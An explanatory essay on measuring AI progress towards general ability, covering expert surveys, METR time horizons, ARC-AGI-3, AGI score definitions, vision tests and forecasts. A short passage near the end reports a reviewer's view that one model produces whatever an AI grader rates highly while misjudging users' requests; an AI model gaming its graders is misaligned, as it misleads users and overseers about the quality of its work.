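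For research by individual staff, Kwa wants to know how Anthropic's researchers now divide their time. If they still spend about half of it coding, the simple formula is roughly right. If they spend much less, other work is probably holding them up, and the coding speed-up must be larger than one would infer from the rise in code. A company could also measure how much AI-written code is still in use six months later, and how many lines AI uses for jobs that people once did by hand.

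None of these figures would show what caused the acceleration. To show that, a company would have to record each improvement that went into a new model, estimate how much computing power it saved, and note whether a person or an AI system proposed, programmed and tested it. Suppose AI's share of the gains rose from 10 to 20 and then 40 per cent over three models. If the total monthly gain also rose, and computing power grew no faster than before, the loop would probably be strengthening. If the total monthly gain stayed flat, AI would be taking over work from people without making research any faster. Outside evaluators would need to check a sample of these records, because assigning credit for an idea requires judgement and a company may have reasons to prefer one answer.

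## How fast has AI moved towards general ability?

An AI company's research can speed up without bringing general intelligence much closer, since the gains may be mostly in programming and mathematics. The oldest evidence on progress towards general ability comes from asking researchers how far their own fields had come. In the 2010s, their answers suggested that human-level AI was centuries away.

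### Five per cent in twenty years

In *AI Progress Estimate*, Robin Hanson, who worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, guessed that the areas of AI he knew best had covered 5 to 10 per cent of the distance to human-level ability over the previous twenty years, without noticeably speeding up. At a 2012 AI conference where he presented a paper, others who had been in the field that long roughly agreed. By 2017 he had put the same question to about 15 experts. He asked about each field as it was defined twenty years earlier, so that the experts couldn't use hindsight to pick the parts that had gone well.

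If a field covers 5 per cent of the distance in 20 years and keeps up the same pace, the whole distance takes

20 ÷ 0.05 = 400 years,

of which 380 are still to come. The next table applies this sum to some of the answers listed in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*.

| Researcher | Field | Year | Distance covered in 20 years | Years still to go at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 2012 | 5% | 380 |
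| Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 2012 | 10% | 180 |
| Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 2013 | 20% | 80 |
| Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | 2014 | under 1% | over 1,980 |
| Henry Kautz | Language | 2016 | 10% | 180 |
| Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | 2017 | under 0.5% | over 3,980 |

In *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI), AI Impacts extrapolated all the answers this way and found a median of 372 years from 2020. But it had also asked machine learning researchers a similar question in 2016, and 107 of their answers gave a median of only 36 years.

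Much of the gap comes from differences in the respondents' experience. Hanson asked only people with at least 20 years in their field. In the 2016 survey, the answers of researchers with less than 10 years' experience implied 24 more years. The figure was 86 years for those with at least 10 years' experience and 142 for those with at least 20, though only eight people were in this last group.

Newcomers and veterans could both be describing the same history correctly. Suppose a field covers 4 per cent of the distance in fifteen slow years and another 8 per cent in the next five. A newcomer who saw only the last five years would have seen progress of 1.6 per cent a year, and at that rate the remaining 88 per cent would take 55 years. A veteran of all twenty years would have seen an average of 0.6 per cent a year, which would take 147 years. AI Impacts also suggests that newcomers may overrate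 the progress they have seen. Hanson's list included fields that nobody in the 2016 survey named, such as analogical reasoning, which may explain part of the remaining gap between 142 and 372 years.

All these figures assume a constant pace, which AI Impacts calls simplistic. Two-thirds of the researchers in the 2016 survey thought their field was speeding up, as did four of the nine who gave Hanson an opinion. Acceleration could greatly shorten the time remaining. A field that covered 5 per cent of the distance in 20 years would need another 380 years at the same pace. If it covered 0.5 per cent a year for the next five years and then doubled its pace every five years, it would finish in about 26 years.

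### How the old answers have held up

Cardie's answer implied human-level language processing in 2093 and Kautz's implied 2196. Both dates now look far too late, because today's language models can discuss almost any subject. At the 2012 conference, by contrast, the program that most impressed Hanson wrote sentences about simple videos. Human judges found 26.7 per cent of its sentences true, and only 7.9 per cent both relevant and important enough to count as describing a salient event.

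AI has advanced almost as far in analogy, Mitchell's field. The early versions of ARC-AGI, François Chollet's series of puzzle tests, require a kind of analogy. The solver sees a few pairs of patterns, works out how the first in each pair became the second, and makes the same change to a new pattern. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 per cent on the first version and 90.4 per cent on the harder second one, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

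*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) offers a smaller clue. The researchers set out to collect simple questions that at least one leading model gets wrong. They planned a category for analogies of the form "A is to B as C is to D", but the finished test contains none. One likely reason is that easy analogies that a leading model gets wrong have become hard to find.

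Mitchell may have been right about the twenty years before 2012, but it was a mistake to extrapolate from them. A single technique, training large neural networks on text, advanced language, tutoring and explanation together, whereas AI Impacts' method assumes that each field progresses at its own speed and dates human-level AI to when the median field reaches that level. Even Husfeldt's field, with its 4,000 years, now has systems that explain their answers in plain English, though the explanations may not match how the systems reached those answers.

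Dollar's answer about grasping is harder to check against these systems, because skill with words and puzzles does not show that a robot can pick up an unfamiliar object. The best-known measures of general AI do not test physical handling. Dollar and another roboticist, Jeff Legault, both reported that progress was accelerating. Legault put his field at 5 per cent in 2016.

Saying what fraction of the distance to general ability AI has covered also requires a scale on which every step is the same size, as every degree is on a thermometer. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no such scale exists for AI, because every measure is of something related to ability and may stretch or compress differences in ability. This undermines both Hanson's "5 per cent" and confident claims that general ability is growing exponentially. The newer measures are more useful for showing what AI can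 do than how far it has to go.

### Longer and longer tasks

METR's time horizon has largely replaced guesses about fractions. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI agents attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve for each agent that relates the chance of success to the time a person needs, as described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The agent's time horizon is the length of task at which that chance is 50 per cent. Task length here means how long the work takes a person, not how long the AI can keep running.

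An agent with a long horizon can still fail often on shorter tasks. If the odds of success halve whenever a task doubles in length, an agent with a horizon of 27 hours would complete four out of five tasks that take a person 6.75 hours. It would reach 99 per cent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes or less.

According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds, and Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours by early 2026. The best models of March 2025 had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimates a horizon of up to 27 hours for the best public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. It used new and harder tasks, so the rise from 12 to 27 hours is not a fair measure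 of progress during 2026.

A doubling every 3.6 months is about a tenfold increase each year, compared with a little over threefold under METR's earlier estimate of a doubling every seven months. The essay *METR Time Horizons* noted the faster pace early in 2026 but forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a large share of their computing power for reinforcement learning and could no longer raise that share quickly. The November estimate shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

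*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), a LessWrong post by ErnestScribbler, recalculates the trend allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A consistent error as large as the differences between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could really be anything from about 12 to 62 hours. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used stronger people for the harder tasks. If it had, those tasks look shorter than they should, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

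The same proportional increase in the time a task takes people can also mean different increases in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete can therefore hide a change in the real pace of progress, and in this case recent progress is more impressive than early progress.

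### Tasks without a clear answer

The 27-hour figure applies to tasks with answers that can be checked. METR's update also included work that needs judgement, and the results were much weaker, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing good tests is a normal part of AI research, so the models are weak at a skill that self-improvement needs.

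Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compares forecasts based on METR's time horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and finds that AI completes far shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts suggest. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI finished with 80 per cent success also grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts.

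The two kinds of data measure somewhat different things. Real work depends on knowing the project, the people and what nobody wrote down, most of which automatically scored tests have to leave out. General ability includes coping with such things, so Naam's comparison is a good reason not to read a 27-hour horizon as the ability to do 27 hours of anyone's job, even if METR's trend holds for the tasks METR tests.

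The contrast is sharpest in mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced problems, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. In the autumn of 2026, AI also contributed to new mathematical research. Besides OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes problem, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. A computer has checked every step of the proof. Kelly and colleagues cite both achievements but also show models failing to count coffee mugs.

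Proving the Riemann hypothesis takes long chains of reasoning and new ideas, both of which matter for general intelligence. But a proof is unusually easy to check. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where results are usually easy to check, and may not extend to other work.

Forecasting world events is a useful test of whether AI is moving towards general ability, because the answers may not be known for months. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on tournaments in which teams of AI forecasters compete with professionals. A score of zero means the two sides did equally well.

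| Season | AI team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The AI team got no closer to the human professionals for a year, then nearly caught up. The remaining gap could easily be due to chance. The best individual forecasters are still human, as four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI forecaster. Even so, the AI team's improvement is some of the clearest evidence of fast progress outside programming and mathematics. This evidence is limited because forecasters get a precise question and, eventually, a definite score, whereas a research manager has to decide which questions are worth asking.

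### Unfamiliar games

The organisation ARC Prize runs Chollet's ARC-AGI tests, which are meant to measure generality directly. Chollet defines generality as learning new skills efficiently, so the tests have to use unfamiliar tasks, because a system could pass a familiar test on knowledge alone.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, drops an AI agent into a simple game without telling it the rules or the goal. The agent has to explore, work out what is going on and make a plan. The score depends on how many actions it takes compared with a person, and the human standard is the second-best of ten first-time players. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level, which has a maximum of 1:

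score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)².

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the person scores 25 per cent, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1 per cent. An agent with a total of 63 per cent could therefore have finished every level, using 26 per cent more actions than the human standard on each.

At the launch, people had solved all 135 games and every leading model scored below 1 per cent. Eight months later the results were very different, but they depend heavily on the set-up. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. In the adapted one, the developer's own software also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses it when it gets too long.

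| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March | 0.37% | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

OpenAI produced the 38.3 per cent figure itself, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains. The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the perfect score in November, and Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes ARC Prize on the standard score.

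Chollet doesn't consider the adapted set-up cheating, provided that the software is available to every customer and wasn't built for this test. He objects to software that contains knowledge of the games. With one such program, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a game the program's makers knew and zero on one they did not. The general-purpose version seems fair, because people also remember their reasoning from one move to the next. The standard score is still informative, because it shows how much depends on the memory that developers add around a model.

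GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels, and it invented a shorthand for keeping track of each game. But ARC Prize measures efficiency by counting only actions, not the computation between them. The best adapted run cost about $19,000.

Developers can also train a model on games similar to those in a test without seeing the test games themselves. Opus 5 was the first Claude model developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, it improved much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It named the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but it did worse than the older model when a game combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thinks training on similar games would produce this pattern. Claims of generality need this kind of check, though this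 is a single private test of one model and provides no evidence about GPT-6 Astra.

ARC Prize does not regard a perfect score as proof of AGI, because its games are small closed worlds. But a system that can play an unfamiliar game without instructions, about as efficiently as a person, has an ability that sceptics reasonably said AI lacked in the spring.

### A single score for general intelligence

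Other researchers have tried to combine many abilities into one number. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Dawn Song and colleagues define AGI as AI that is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult. They took ten abilities from a well-established psychological theory of human intelligence and made each worth up to ten points, so a score of 100 per cent means AGI.

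| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Hanson's arithmetic now gives a date of early 2029 instead of 2392. The total rose by 30 points in about two and a half years, so at that rate the remaining 43 would take roughly three and a half more. But the method is no sounder than it was before, because three of the ten abilities did not improve at all, and the total can keep rising for years without any progress on them.

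Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights because a system that scored 90 per cent for speed and nothing for long-term memory would still collect nine points from the two together. Reynolds doubts that anyone should call a system generally intelligent if it can't retain anything new between sessions. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would reduce GPT-5's total to zero, because it scored zero for storing memories. That is too harsh, since GPT-5 was plainly more general than GPT-4. A good measure should probably fall somewhere between adding and multiplying.

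*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have largely ignored psychologists' definition of general intelligence. That definition is based on the fact that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. GPT-5's scores range from zero to ten, so a high score in mathematics is a poor guide to its memory. Such a profile would be very unusual in an adult. GPT-5's uneven scores give some support, at least for machines, to Alison Gopnik's view that intelligence is not one quantity.

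### Simple questions and steady answers

Unlike famous theorems, the questions in *Humanity's First Exam* are ones that most people find easy. One example is to count the mugs at the front of a photograph that have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues wrote the original questions and close variants, 544 in total, in groups of four, and gave them to 18 models.

The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and all four variants, their average fell to 85.8 per cent. Weaker models fell much further. All five could solve every group at least some of the time, so their failures are mostly due to inconsistency rather than a lack of ability.

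Lapses matter more in long tasks than in short ones. If an agent gets each step right 97 per cent of the time and cannot notice its mistakes, it will complete 20 steps without error 54 per cent of the time and 100 steps less than 5 per cent of the time. Agents do notice many of their mistakes, or they could not have such long time horizons, but checking helps only with errors they can detect.

The test makes models look worse than they would on an ordinary set of easy questions, because it is based only on starting questions that at least one of five models got wrong in May or June 2026. Its most informative result is that vision accounts for 73 per cent of the errors. Giving a model more time to reason helped far less with pictures than with text.

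Models trailed people by much more on two other tests of vision. *HumanSightBench* (2026) contains 2,876 visual questions, all of which people had solved. The best of eight models got 65.6 per cent right when allowed three tries. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) focuses on tasks that require looking at a picture repeatedly, such as counting the separate regions in a drawing. GPT-5.5 solved 9 of the 85 tasks and Claude Fable 5 solved 3, while three people averaged 96.1 per cent.

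The last of these results dates from July, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 were also close to zero in the spring, so the gap may not last. For now, though, it is hard to call a system generally able if it can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis but can't reliably count shapes.

Learning on the job is probably a more important gap than vision. Reynolds describes how models make up for their lack of lasting memory with very long inputs and with external notes that they look up when needed. The adapted set-up for ARC-AGI-3 similarly lets a model build on what it has learned within a game, but it doesn't change the model's weights. An employee who kept excellent notes but never got better at the job would be useful up to a point. Whether notes can substitute for real learning over months is an open question, and it matters for Yudkowsky's argument that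 a mind may need some experience but not much.

AI models' judgement about what people want has not improved steadily either. Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as having very high intelligence and very low wisdom. He says it solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user was asking for, and that it is good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. This is one reviewer's impression, though he reports that most users' reactions were also negative. It suggests that training on checkable rewards can improve a model's problem-solving without improving its judgement about what users want.

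### How forecasts have moved

When AI Impacts asked researchers directly in 2016, their median estimate was a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence within 40 years (by 2056). That matches the date implied by their answers about fractions, though other ways of asking gave less consistent results.

Researchers from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities ran a more recent survey that also covered economic effects. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they questioned about 560 people, including economists, people who work in AI, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions). Larry Swedroe's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports that 61 per cent of the economists expected moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, but the experts' median forecast for economic growth was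 only 2.5 per cent a year, close to the historical trend.

The groups disagreed less than one might expect. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* reports that the AI experts and the public gave somewhat more weight to rapid progress, and the superforecasters to slow progress, but opinions varied widely within every group. All three groups answered before the autumn's mathematical results.

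Those results led some people to shorten their forecasts. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November 2026, that he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. The researcher Ege Erdil was more cautious in a debate that Patel published two weeks later. He gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040.

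Forecasters can also overestimate AI progress, and one prediction from early 2026 looks too high. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher guessed that by the end of the year AI agents would have a time horizon of more than 100 hours on the sort of software tasks METR used. The November figure was 27 hours. The harder tasks make the comparison imperfect, and companies may have better models that they have not released.

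Forecasters with the same data can differ by ten years, partly because they are forecasting different things. Matching the best researchers at research is much easier than automating all work, including nursing and plumbing. Forecasters also disagree about how far AI's skill at checkable tasks will extend to other tasks. Patel treats mathematics as the first field of many, while someone who gives more weight to METR's judgement tasks, or to Naam's figures from inside OpenAI, will treat it as the easiest. Another disagreement is whether AI's contribution to its own development, which METR credits with most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, will keep growing.

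### Results that would show progress is general

Another perfect score on a famous test would be weak evidence of general ability, because companies can train for any test once it is famous. Evaluators would learn more by choosing perhaps twenty kinds of work in advance and keeping the tasks secret. The list should include work that requires close visual inspection, work that only an expert can judge, and work with physical objects. Skilled people would do the same tasks, and judges would score the results without knowing which came from a machine.

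The evaluators could then calculate a time horizon for each kind of work and measure how quickly it doubled. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about a hundredfold in two years, while one that doubles every year grows only fourfold. If most of the twenty were doubling within six months or so, including kinds of work that no company had trained for, even a sceptic should accept that progress was general. If horizons in programming and mathematics kept growing rapidly while those in judgement and vision took a year or more to double, AI would be getting both more powerful and more uneven.

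Evaluators need to test learning separately. They could give a model an unfamiliar job for two months, with the feedback a new employee would get, and compare its improvement with the employee's. They should also give the model's notes to a fresh copy. If the copy did just as well, the improvement would be due to the notes. If the notes also improved performance as much in the second month as in the first, the missing long-term memory would matter much less than Reynolds thinks.

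*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. At that price, testing twenty kinds of work would cost over $20 million. That is a large sum for a research group but a trivial one for the companies whose models would be tested. The companies would have to pay without controlling the tasks.
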